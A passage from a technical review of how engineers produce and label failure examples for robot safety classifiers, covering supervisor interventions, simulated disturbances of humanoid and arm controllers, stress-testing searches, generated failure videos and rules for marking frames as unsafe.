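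The robot's own policy also adds variety, but its failures change as engineers improve it, so recordings of them become less relevant.

### Using interventions instead of completed failures

A supervisor can also stop the robot just before it fails, and an engineer can then use the moment of intervention as a negative example. Companies that test self-driving vehicles already record such moments and call them *disengagements*, because the human monitor disengages the automatic controls. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, trained a pavement robot on them. (An earlier study of learning from human interventions, *Trial without Error* by Saunders and colleagues, demonstrated the idea only in simulation.)

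The robot was a four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a wide-angle camera. It drove itself along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. When the robot hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to, the person took over, steered it back to the pavement and switched the automatic controls on again. In six hours the robot covered 17.4 km and the person took over 1,926 times, on average once every 9 metres or 11 seconds. That is close to the rate at which Gandhi and colleagues' drone crashed, so takeovers do not supply negative examples much faster than collisions. They do protect the robot, but they require a person's full attention.

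The researchers trained a network on these recordings to predict the probability of a disengagement at each step of a planned sequence of steering commands. The robot then chose the sequence with the lowest sum of predicted probabilities. On 2.3 km of pavement that was not in the training data, it drove an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements. A policy trained to imitate the same recordings, with the last two metres before each disengagement removed, averaged 13.4 metres.

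This comparison suggests that the negatives helped a great deal, but it probably overstates their effect. The researchers had collected some of the recordings with the weaker methods in their comparison, so the imitation policy learned partly from poor driving. In another test, they drove the robot along 1.3 km of new pavement, trained the network further on those recordings and repeated the route. The average distance rose from 101 to 218 metres. This shows that the robot can improve on a known route, but not how much the extra training would help elsewhere.

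The supervision costs nothing extra if a company already pays someone to watch the robot during tests. Otherwise, as Kahn, Abbeel and Levine acknowledge, constant monitoring is "both tedious and costly".

Unlike a collision, a disengagement records a person's judgement that a failure has happened or is close. A nervous supervisor may take over two metres from a parked bicycle and a relaxed one at half a metre, so similar images can get opposite labels. Some interventions are unnecessary because the robot would have turned away in time, but the recordings can't show which ones. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to predict when the supervisor would intervene, whether or not the intervention is needed. In *LaND* the same label covers collisions, streets and driveways, so the classifier's output doesn't show which of these the robot is approaching.

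*BADGR*, also by Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, describes a self-supervised navigation system, which learns without a supervisor's labels. It gives the example of a field of tall grass. A robot that navigates only by the shape of its surroundings may treat the grass as an obstacle and get stuck, although it could drive straight through. The robot can learn that the grass is passable only by touching it, and a careful supervisor might take over before it does. In later work, the three researchers object that such methods, including both *BADGR* and the crash drone, typically assume catastrophic failures are acceptable.

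### When to stop recording

An operator who sees a robot failing will usually stop it quickly, which protects the equipment but shortens the part of the recording that shows the failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect task failures from the internal activity of networks that control robot arms. In simulation, failed attempts with one of these networks, OpenVLA, ran until a time limit, and 64 to 66% of their frames came after the failure had begun. On a physical arm that put a pot and its lid on a stove or stacked cups, the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, and only 9 to 14% of the frames in those attempts came after the failure had begun.

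Suppose the arm drops the lid 18 seconds into an attempt. If the operator stops it at 20 seconds, 10% of the recording shows the failure, or 40 frames at this robot's 20 frames per second. If the arm keeps going until a limit of 51 seconds, 65% of the recording shows the failure, or 660 frames.

The lost frames matter because Ahmed and colleagues took their negative examples only from after the failure had begun. They left out earlier frames of failed attempts, since the robot may still have been doing the right thing. The 11 failed stove attempts therefore supplied roughly 440 negative frames, all from the first two seconds of a failure, when a failing attempt still looks much like a successful one. The recordings contained little of the more obvious behaviour that follows, such as an arm hovering over the table with nothing in its hand.

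The monitors performed much worse on the physical robot. Performance here is the probability that a monitor scores a random failed attempt higher than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main monitor reached 0.89 to 1.00 with OpenVLA in simulation, but only 0.70 on the physical robot's stove task and 0.60 on its cup task. With 19 and 22 attempts, neither real-robot result was clearly better than chance.

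A shortage of attempts is unlikely to explain the lower scores of the robot's monitors. Ahmed and colleagues trained monitors on equally small random samples of the simulated attempts, and these still reached a median of 0.86 to 1.00. When they trained the robot's monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, the scores did not rise with the number of attempts. They conclude that the limit is how much of each failure the recordings contain. However, the simulated and physical recordings also differ in the policy, the tasks and the cameras, which could also affect the scores. Retraining the monitors on simulated recordings cut off two seconds after each failure would test the explanation more directly.

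If every failed attempt runs to a time limit and successful attempts end earlier, a classifier may learn to recognise long attempts rather than failures. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with a simple rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. Depending on the tasks, the rule raised an alarm a median of 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the monitor took 10 to 28 steps, so the monitor was not merely measuring time.

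The best moment to stop therefore depends on what the classifier has to learn. A classifier that predicts collisions learns mainly from the images before contact, so a recording that ends at the moment of impact loses little. Stopping half a second earlier loses more, because the recording doesn't show whether or when the collision would have happened. A classifier that has to recognise a slow failure, such as a leaking container, also needs footage of the aftermath, so the operator should let the robot continue for a fixed time if this is safe.

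### Failures that nobody can stage

Experimenters can't injure people to record what a robot's sensors register during an injury, or keep destroying robots they can't afford to replace. Every training example of these failures therefore has to come from a substitute, and each substitute omits something the classifier may need.

A delivery robot must not run into pedestrians. Causing this failure by driving into volunteers at low speed still risks hurting them, and it would not show how people react to a fast robot. The engineer could use padded dummies, which the robot can hit at full speed. A dummy provides realistic images of the last metre before contact, but it doesn't step aside, change its mind or run out from behind a parked car. Recordings of supervisors taking control of the robot near real pedestrians contain this behaviour, but they end before contact, so they can't show which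 situations would have led to an injury.

If the robot is too valuable to lose, the engineer can crash a cheaper one with the same camera. The images may be similar, but a lighter robot stops in a shorter distance if its brakes are equally strong. A state from which the cheap robot can still avoid a wall may already be a doomed state for the expensive one, so a classifier trained on the cheap robot's labels would miss failures on the expensive one. The engineer can correct for this if they know the braking distance of both robots. They can't make this correction for a failure that depends on the expensive robot's own mechanics, such as a walking robot losing its balance on a wet floor.

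## Producing failures in simulation and by generating recordings

A simulated walking robot can fall thousands of times without damage, and the simulator can stand it up again instantly. The simulator also stores the exact position of every object, so it can label most collisions and falls automatically. The engineer still has to make the simulated robot fail in ways that resemble real failures.

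### Disturbing a working controller

A full-scale humanoid robot weighs 30 to 80 kg, and a single uncontrolled fall can wreck its sensors and motors. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to warn that a Unitree G1 humanoid is about to fall, so that a second controller can take over and protect its head and hands. The classifier has to recognise when a fall has become unavoidable, because the second controller should not take over while the robot can still regain its balance.

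The researchers started with a controller that could already walk in any direction. From experiments on physical robots they identified six causes of falls, and they reproduced each one in simulation:

| Cause | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Adds 2 to 10 times as much noise as the controller met in training |
| Push | Suddenly changes the torso's speed by up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways |
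| Slip | Moves the supporting foot horizontally at 1 m/s in a random direction |
| Trip | Adds unfamiliar terrain and obstacles up to 15 cm high |
| Delay | Waits up to 0.2 seconds between sensing and acting |
| Changed mechanics | Makes the joints 0.2 to 3 times as stiff and damped, and shifts the centre of mass by 10 cm |

Real falls often have several causes, so each simulated run includes one to three, chosen in proportion to how often they occur together in practice. For example, a foot may slip while commands are delayed. This produced 81,920 trajectories, about seven times the number of crashes in the drone experiment. Each trajectory includes attempts to recover before the eventual fall, which gives the classifier positive examples of a robot that is stumbling but could still avoid falling.

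The main argument for this procedure is that the falls start during ordinary walking. Earlier work on protective falling typically assumed that the robot falls from a standing position, but a robot that trips mid-stride is already moving and has its limbs in different positions.

The classifier receives the robot's tilt and rotation speed and the angle and speed of every joint. Meng and colleagues labelled the first two thirds of each run as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling, and they left the frames in between out of training. They tried three lengths for the falling period:

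| Period labelled as falling | Stable moments that raise a false alarm | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

(The paper's text pairs the 0.41-second warning with the 0.1-second period, but its results table gives the values above.)

The classifier runs 50 times a second on the robot, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would mean almost two false alarms a minute if they were spread evenly. They probably cluster around stumbles, and undisturbed walking should produce fewer. Meng and colleagues don't report how many falls the classifier missed.

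They also tested the system on a physical G1. They pushed it from the front, back and side as it walked, let it step off a 30 cm platform, and tripped it while it ran at 3 m/s. In the push tests, the classifier reliably triggered the protective controller after strong pushes and raised no false alarms after gentle ones. This is encouraging for a classifier trained on simulated falls, but the researchers don't say how many pushes they tested.

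The recordings are specific to the controller that produced them. When Meng and colleagues switched to a controller with a different gait, they had to retrain the classifier because the robot's movements had changed. Retraining took only about five minutes on one graphics card, but it requires a new set of simulated falls.

An engineer also has to choose how strong to make the disturbances. Disturbances that are too weak rarely make the robot fail, and ones that are too strong make it fail so quickly that the recording shows little of the lead-up. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) describes a drone simulator that increases a disturbance, such as wind or payload, until the controller's success rate falls to a threshold such as 10%. Disturbances somewhat below this limit should produce a useful mixture of failures and recoveries. For robot arms, *Taming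 VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) introduces RoboStress, a set of simulated execution errors that reduces the need to put physical arms in potentially damaging conditions.

### Running an ordinary policy among obstacles

Researchers can also produce failures by changing the policy's surroundings rather than the policy itself. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) put a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book on a simulated table. They then ran π0.5, a general-purpose policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. They placed the obstacles where the arm was likely to pass, such as near the can or on the way to the basket, and drew new positions before every run.

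The policy received its usual instruction, which did not mention the obstacles, and ran without artificial disturbance. In 88.6% of the 5,000 runs, it violated a safety constraint at least once by disturbing an object it should have avoided. The simulation took about five days on one graphics processor. At every step the program logged the distance from the arm to each obstacle and the position of every object, so researchers can label individual frames without watching the videos.

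These failures are the policy's own mistakes, so they don't depend on anyone's list of possible causes. Many happened in successful runs. The policy completed its task in 1,324 runs, but only about 570 runs were free of violations, so at least 750 successful runs were unsafe.

Tabbara and colleagues used these recordings to test whether existing vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could label failures. They did not train their safety filter on the recordings. The best of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the 250 safe frames but only 56.4% of the 250 frames with a violation. Two models labelled every frame safe, which still gave them 50% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models were too unreliable to define failure for a filter, and they calculated it from the simulated distances instead.

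The filter learned by trial and error in simulation. It takes a written constraint, such as "avoid the wine bottle", and estimates how close the robot would come to violating it if the robot took a proposed action and then did its best to comply. If the margin is too small, the filter generates alternative actions and, among those it rates as safe, picks the one closest to the original. The researchers tested one version that received the exact positions of all objects and another that relied on camera images. In each task, a simple scripted controller that ignored the constraint proposed the actions. The table shows the averages over 50 scenes.

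| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: runs completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |

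The filter clearly responds to the written constraint, but it is far from safe. The robot still hit a forbidden object in almost half the runs when moving a block. In the wiping task, the camera version reduced the number of scenes with a collision by only six out of 50, and it almost stopped the robot from cleaning. The arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it. The filter also performed worse with objects that were not in its training data. In a separate test where the controller steered straight at a forbidden object, the collision rate was 26% with familiar objects and 52% with unfamiliar ones.

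### Searching for the most likely failure

A well-developed system may fail so rarely that random disturbances and crowded scenes produce few examples. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. A collision with an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, for example, shows little about the car under test.

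Let *s*~*t*~ be the state of the simulation at step *t*, and *x*~*t*~ the disturbance at that step, such as a gust of wind. An engineer supplies a probability density *p*(*x*~*t*~ | *s*~*t*~) for the disturbances. If they are independent over time, the likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of these densities. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of its logarithms, so the problem becomes

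maximise Σ log *p*(*x*~*t*~ | *s*~*t*~), provided that the last state is in the failure set.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the highest total reward, can solve this. The program controls the surroundings, not the robot. At each step it chooses a disturbance and receives log *p*(*x*~*t*~ | *s*~*t*~) as its reward, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes an optional term that distinguishes between runs that end without a failure. If the term is the distance to the nearest wall, for instance, the program can learn which disturbances bring the robot closer to a crash before it has caused one.

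Suppose a drone flies past a wall in four steps and hits the wall if the gusts towards the wall add up to 4. If the gusts follow a standard normal distribution, then log *p*(*x*) is −*x*²/2 plus a constant. One gust of strength 4 and three calm steps score −4²/2 = −8. Four gusts of strength 1 score 4 × (−1²/2) = −2. The second sequence is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the search returns a steady wind instead of one violent gust.

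Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. The search needs no information about how the system works inside, and one version controls only the simulator's random number generator. Engineers still use the approach, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes using it to test ships.

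A safety classifier needs to train on many different failures, so finding only the most likely one is of limited use. Newer methods try to sample from the whole range of likely failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample over many small steps, to produce failures of a simulated car at an intersection. Its samples reached a coverage of 0.80, measured against failures found by random simulation. The cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most promising disturbances, produced too many unlikely failures and missed two prominent groups of likely ones.

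Diffusion models can also miss failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that an imbalance in the training data made a model miss collisions with cars entering an intersection from some roads. The researchers solved this by training a separate model for each scenario, but that requires knowing the scenarios in advance.

### Editing successful recordings

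Engineers can also create failures from recordings of successful runs. Pacaud and colleagues use different methods for simulated and real recordings. In simulation, their program changes the arm's actions in one step of a successful run, such as grasping a cup. The gripper may stay open, close beside the cup, pick up the wrong object, or put the right one in the wrong place. The simulator then runs the altered step, so the images show its physical consequences.

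Nobody can rerun a real recording with different actions. The researchers considered altering the images with a generative model but judged that such models did not yet reproduce physics reliably. They therefore edit recordings in only two ways. They change the written instruction, or they replace the final image with the first one so that the robot seems to have achieved nothing. They also create faulty written plans, for example by deleting a step or putting two steps in the wrong order.

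The training set contains about 18,200 examples from simulation and 12,700 from real recordings, roughly half of them failures. To check that the edits were realistic, Pacaud and colleagues ran an existing policy on 92 simulated tasks and classified three failures per task by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their edited data.

*Guardian* is a vision-language model trained to look at images from before and after a step and decide whether the robot completed it. On three sets of real recordings not used in its training, its accuracy was 86%, 77% and 85%. GPT-4o, a general model without this specialised training, reached 80%, 77% and 79%, so Guardian's advantage was at most six percentage points.

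The benefit was larger on a physical arm that could retry a step up to three times after a detected failure. The arm's tasks were putting food in a box, arranging fruit and stacking cups. It made 60 attempts under normal conditions and 60 in which a person moved or swapped objects.

| Failure detector | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
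| Same model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| *Guardian* | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Even the untrained detector helped a great deal when a person interfered, because it let the arm try again. The difference between the last two rows is a better measure of the effect of the failure data. It is 16 successes under normal conditions and 13 with interference.

These edits are less suitable for training a safety classifier because many show only task failures, such as a cup on the wrong shelf. An edited real recording shows an object falling or breaking only if the original did. *Guardian* also evaluates a step only after the arm has finished it, and takes an average of 4.3 seconds to produce its reasoning and answer, so it can tell the robot to pick up a dropped cup but can't prevent the drop.

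### Generating video of failures

A world model can produce footage of physical failures that never took place. For *FailureGen*, Santhosh and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot as it picked up a reel, passed it from one arm to the other and placed it on a stack. Of 80 recordings, 35 showed the robot missing the reel, letting it slip, or dropping it during the handover. The researchers then expanded this small collection in four stages:

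1. They trained an existing world model further on 66 of the recordings, including successes and failures, so that it could predict video from this robot's movements.
2. They marked when each failure began and ended, and matched it with successful recordings at the same stage of the task.
3. They inserted the motion from the failure into the successful recording's sequence of movements. The world model started from the successful recording's first image and generated about three seconds of video.
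4. Vision-language models labelled the events in each video, and human reviewers checked the results and removed unusable clips.

The motion comes from a real failure, so nobody has to guess how a gripper slips. The new scene changes the reel's position and surroundings, which affects where the reel lands. In one generated clip, the robot drops a blue reel on the table, although it held on to that reel throughout the original recording.

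The same motion may have a different outcome in another scene. Suppose a gripper opens too early and drops a reel beside the stack. If the reel in the new scene is already above the stack, the same motion places it correctly. Copying the label from the original failure would then teach the classifier that a correct placement is a failure. Santhosh and colleagues therefore label each generated video by what it shows, even if they intended it to show something else.

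They combined each of 27 failures with two successful scenes and generated two videos per combination, 108 in total. Of these, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. They did not select the other 33 as failure clips. Across all their experiments with this robot, they discarded about 10% of the generated videos as unusable. If that rate applies here, roughly 20 of the 33 were probably usable videos without a clear failure. Copying the original labels would have mislabelled those videos.

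Simulated disturbances need the same check. *DiMuRe* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separately records whether the program applied a disturbance, whether it had a physical effect, and whether the robot completed its task. Even a disturbance that visibly moves an object may not cause a failure.

The detector trained on both kinds of data found five more of the 36 test failures than the detector trained only on real data. It also raised no alarms in 41 successful recordings, while the other detector raised alarms in five of them. Average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks failures above other moments across all thresholds, rose from 0.41 with real data alone to 0.51 with both.

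This comparison is preliminary for several reasons. Even if the augmented detector found the same 28 failures and five more, the difference could be due to chance. When two equally good detectors disagree on five failures, one of them will find all five about one time in 16. The detectors also trained for different numbers of steps and on different proportions of positive and negative examples. These choices matter, since another detector trained only on real data, with fewer safe examples and fewer training steps, found just 21 failures. The researchers also corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings after looking at false alarms, which could have favoured one of the detectors.

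In a second experiment, Santhosh and colleagues tested two sizes of another vision-language model on three tasks. Generated data improved accuracy in five of the six combinations. The smaller model's accuracy at recognising whether a robot had put a can in a drawer rose from 84.4% to 97.0%, but its accuracy stayed at 58.5% when the robot's task was to put laboratory tubes in a rack. The difference between a tube in its slot and one just outside it may be too small for either the world model or the detector to represent well.

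### How simulated failures differ from real ones

Many failures involve contact, which simulators can get badly wrong. In Meng and colleagues' simulator, the simplified shapes of neighbouring robot parts overlapped slightly, although the real parts fit together precisely. The simulator treated the overlap as a collision and calculated enormous forces that would not exist on the real robot. The researchers had to ignore these forces and use the loads on the joints instead. Otherwise, an automatic rule that labels high contact forces as damage would have marked harmless movements as unsafe.

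Some simulated causes also only approximate the real ones. The program imitates a slip by suddenly moving the supporting foot, which differs from a foot gradually losing its grip on a wet floor. Meng and colleagues say their system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although falls on stairs and ledges often cause the most severe damage.

A simulator can also hide timing problems. Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes about 220 milliseconds to choose a replacement action, but the arm needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator pauses until the filter finishes, whereas a physical arm would by then be more than four commands behind. A simpler version takes only 43 milliseconds, but with camera images it completed 33% of the three-block stacks, compared with 52% for the slower version.

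Simulated images differ from real ones too. To measure how much this matters, Pacaud and colleagues trained the same detector on different parts of their data and tested it on real recordings. The table shows its accuracy on their three test sets:

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure training | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated recordings only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
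| Edited real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training only on simulated recordings raised accuracy on simulated tests from 65% to 82%, but on real recordings it helped slightly in one case and reduced accuracy by nine points in another. Training only on edited real recordings wasn't much better. Training on both clearly worked best, perhaps because the simulated failures provide physical variety while the real recordings show what a real camera sees. Part of the improvement may come from having more data, since accuracy also rose when the researchers added more examples of both kinds.

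The fall predictor may have transferred more easily because it uses joint and tilt measurements instead of images. The physical evidence for the protective movements that follow its warning is narrower than the simulated evidence. In simulation, these movements reduced the peak contact force by 59% compared with switching the motors to a passive damping mode. On the physical robot, Meng and colleagues measured the impulse of the impact, which was 22% lower than with damping. In simulation, the impulse was 18% lower, although they calculated it over a different length of time.

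Simulated searches can also find failures that occur on physical robots. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail at grasping, insertion or drawer opening. In tests on physical robots, some of these shapes also made the grasping and insertion policies fail. Such tests can show that a simulated failure is real, but finding failures that the simulator never produces requires recordings from the physical robot.

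## Labelling: deciding which moments count as unsafe

A recording of a drone hitting a wall shows that a failure happened, but a classifier learns from individual moments, and each one needs a label. At 10 frames per second, a 10-second flight contains about 100 images. The drone has an open corridor ahead of it in the first image and touches the wall in the last. Somewhere in between, it passes the point after which braking can no longer prevent the collision. The classifier will miss failures if an engineer places that point too late, and raise false alarms if they place it too early.

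### Finding the moment of failure

Sensors and simulators often record the moment of failure automatically. The crash drone's accelerometer registered each impact, and a simulator can log the exact step when two objects touch. Where real contact would be unsafe, Raistrick and colleagues suggest using a proximity sensor and counting any approach within about 10 cm as a collision. A classifier trained this way predicts near-collisions, which gives it a small safety margin.

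Some recordings contain only video, so a person has to step through the frames to find the impact. In *FPV-CRASH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to automate this for videos from a drone's own camera. A program receives the complete video and must return the time of the major impact after which the drone does not regain control. An earlier light contact, such as brushing a branch, doesn't count.

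The dataset contains 1,052 clips, half with a crash and half without, from about 40 YouTube compilations of crashes and three of normal flights. The researchers left out crashes without visible or highly credible contact, such as those where the picture goes black first. One annotator marked a single frame in each of the 526 crash clips, and a second annotator marked 53 of these clips independently. The two agreed to within half a second on 85.7% of them and to within a second on 95.2%. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 53, so the comparison may cover fewer.)

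The researchers' reference model takes one frame from each tenth of a clip, scores how close each frame seems to be to the crash, and returns a weighted average of the ten frames' times. The table compares its results on 105 test clips with those of a rule that always guesses that the crash comes 79.6% of the way through.

| | Fixed guess | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.12 s | 0.56 s |
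| Median error | 0.66 s | 0.33 s |
| Within 0.5 s | 37% | 66% |
| Within 1 s | 58% | 86% |

With a larger image-recognition network, the mean error was 0.55 s, but the researchers consider this difference too small to be reliable. The fixed guess does fairly well because the clips end, on average, about two seconds after the impact. The model may also rely on this pattern, which other recordings may not share. Its mean error rose to 0.72 s on compilations kept out of training.

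At 10 frames per second, a half-second error is five frames, which may be longer than the whole period the engineer wants to label unsafe. The model is therefore more useful for finding the right part of a long video, where a person can mark the exact frame.

### Counting back from the failure

The simplest labelling rule marks the last *K* frames, up to and including the one showing the impact, as unsafe and all earlier frames as safe.

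Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at 2 m/s, recording 10 camera frames per second, and hits the wall in frame 100. The table shows how *K* affects the labels of the last nine frames.

| Frame | Time left | Distance left | *K* = 2 | *K* = 4 | *K* = 6 | *K* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0.8 s | 1.6 m | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 93 | 0.7 s | 1.4 m | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
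| 94 | 0.6 s | 1.2 m | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 95 | 0.5 s | 1.0 m | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 96 | 0.4 s | 0.8 m | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 97 | 0.3 s | 0.6 m | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 98 | 0.2 s | 0.4 m | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 99 | 0.1 s | 0.2 m | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 100 | 0 s | 0 m | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Raising *K* from 2 to 8 changes the labels of frames 93 to 98. If the drone can decelerate at 4 m/s² and takes 0.1 seconds to react, it needs 0.7 m to stop, so it is in a doomed state from frame 97 onwards. Setting *K* to 2 therefore labels frames 97 and 98 as safe although the drone can no longer avoid the wall, while *K* = 8 labels frames 93 to 96 as unsafe although it could still stop. With *K* = 4, the unsafe labels match the doomed frames exactly, but a filter that brakes only at the first of these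 frames brakes too late. The smallest useful value is 5, which also labels frame 96 as unsafe, when the drone can still stop.

The right value also depends on speed. Let *f* be the number of frames per second, *δ* the reaction delay, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. With *n* steps left, the drone is *v* × *n*/*f* from the wall, and it is doomed if this is less than its stopping distance:

*v* × *n*/*f* < *v* × *δ* + *v*²/(2*a*), which simplifies to *n* < *f* × (*δ* + *v*/(2*a*)).

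For this drone, the limit is 2.25 steps at 1 m/s, 3.5 at 2 m/s and 6 at 4 m/s. If recordings include several speeds, a single *K* will be too short for the fast flights or too cautious for the slow ones.

A larger *K* can also make the labels harder to predict. Raistrick and colleagues measured this in a photorealistic simulator of building interiors, where a simulated robot wandered at random. At each step it moved 25 cm forward with a probability of 60% and otherwise turned left or right. To imitate the crash drone's near/far labels, the researchers trained a separate network for each of four values of *K*, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They scored the networks by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the network flags):

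F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table also includes their own method, which predicts how many steps remain before a collision.

| F1 score | *K* = 2 | *K* = 4 | *K* = 6 | *K* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near/far labels | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Distribution over steps | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The scores probably fall because an image contains less information about events further ahead. Just before a collision, the obstacle fills the view. Several steps earlier, the robot may still turn away, so two nearly identical images can have opposite labels. This robot moves forward with probability 0.6 at each step, so the probability that it does so eight times in a row is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The crash drone flew straight until it hit something, and Gandhi and colleagues discarded the middle frames of each flight, so its labels were probably more consistent.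 The share of unsafe images at each *K* also affects F1, but Raistrick and colleagues don't report it.

Raistrick and colleagues' own network returns eleven probabilities, one for each number of steps from zero to nine and one for "ten or more". Each image's label is the number of steps that passed before the collision. Near/far labels contain less information: with *K* = 8, an image one step from a wall has the same label as an image seven steps away. They think the network benefits from learning these related predictions together, but F1 improves by only 0.01 to 0.04, and they report no measure of spread.

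Predicting a distribution has a clearer advantage over predicting a single number of steps. A network that minimises the squared error learns the average, which can be misleading. Suppose a robot approaching a doorway hits the frame after two steps half the time, and otherwise passes through and hits something after ten. The average is six steps, which makes the doorway look safer than it is, and the robot never actually collides at six. With a distribution, the engineer can see the 50% chance of a collision within two steps and decide whether it is acceptable.

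Averages also overestimate distance when a robot wanders. Raistrick and colleagues consider a robot 20 steps from a wall that has an 80% chance of moving towards it each time and a 20% chance of moving away. It gets 0.6 steps closer each time on average, so it takes about 33 steps to reach the wall. In their simulator, the networks that predicted one number overestimated the distance to the nearest obstacle in 90% of cases, with a mean error of 0.96 m. With the networks that predicted a distribution, the researchers estimated the distance as the first step at which the total probability of a collision passed a chosen limit. This overestimated the distance in 60% of cases and reduced the mean error to 0.58 m.

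All of these methods need a known end point, which is missing if an operator stopped the robot before the collision.

### Testing whether the robot could still recover

In a simulator, engineers can test directly whether a robot could still have avoided a failure. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) do this for a four-legged robot that has to stay upright when something pushes or pulls it. The robot has an ordinary walking policy and a separate recovery policy, and a classifier decides when to switch between them. The researchers label its training data as follows:

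1. They run the walking policy in simulation with random commands and strong external forces.
2. When the robot falls or its body touches the ground, they save its complete state at each of the 150 steps before the failure. At 50 steps per second, this covers three seconds.
3. They train the recovery policy, starting some of its practice runs from these saved states.
4. They restart the simulator from each saved state and let the recovery policy take over.
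5. They label the state safe if the robot recovers and unsafe if it doesn't.

The researchers call the resulting classifier a safety critic, although it learns from these yes-or-no labels and does not estimate the walking policy's future risk. It receives only measurements that a physical robot can take, such as its tilt and joint positions. The recovery policy takes over when the classifier's score falls below 0.9.

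Counting back puts the boundary at the same time before every fall, while restarting finds it separately for each one. After a sudden, violent push, recovery may become impossible almost immediately. If a weaker force gradually pulls the robot over, the recovery policy may still save it half a second before the fall. A fixed *K* would give the wrong label in at least one of these cases.

These labels depend on the recovery policy, because the test tries only that policy and not every action the robot could take. If the robot recovers, the state was not doomed, at least in the simulator. If it falls, the state may have been doomed, or the recovery policy may not have been good enough. The errors therefore tend to be safe states labelled unsafe, and a better recovery policy will change some of those labels to safe.

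Results from Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that different recovery policies would produce very different labels, although the researchers didn't compare such labels directly. They trained one version of the recovery policy without a formula for how far the robot must shift its feet to withstand a force. Under forces of 300 to 600 newtons, the complete system kept the robot upright in 31% of cases with this version, compared with 91% with the normal version. Many states from which the normal version recovers would therefore probably be labelled unsafe if the weaker version were used.

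This dependence is useful for a filter as long as the same recovery policy takes over on the real robot. The filter has to predict whether that policy can save the robot, even if a perfect one could save it from more states. If engineers replace the recovery policy, they need to label the states again.

Under strong forces, the learned labels also seem to work better than a simple rule. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a rule that switched policies whenever the body rolled or pitched faster than 1 radian per second, the success rate fell from 91% to 68%. Under forces below 300 newtons, both versions succeeded in more than 99% of cases. All these figures come from simulation, where the program can restore a saved state exactly, but nobody can return a physical robot to the middle of a fall with the same speed and joint positions.

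### Formal rules and graded damage

A household robot can fail without a collision or a fall, for example by carrying an open jar across the kitchen. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Their simulated robot arm performs 200 household tasks, each with its own safety rules. Two kinds of rule cover all of them:

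- **Always:** for example, a glass must never topple.
- **Weak until:** for example, the robot must not lift a jar until the jar is closed. A robot that never lifts the jar also satisfies this rule.

A program turns each rule into an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and conditions for moving between them. At every simulation step, the program checks whether statements such as "the jar is closed" are true and updates the automaton. When the robot breaks a rule, the automaton enters a violation state and stays there until the end of the run.

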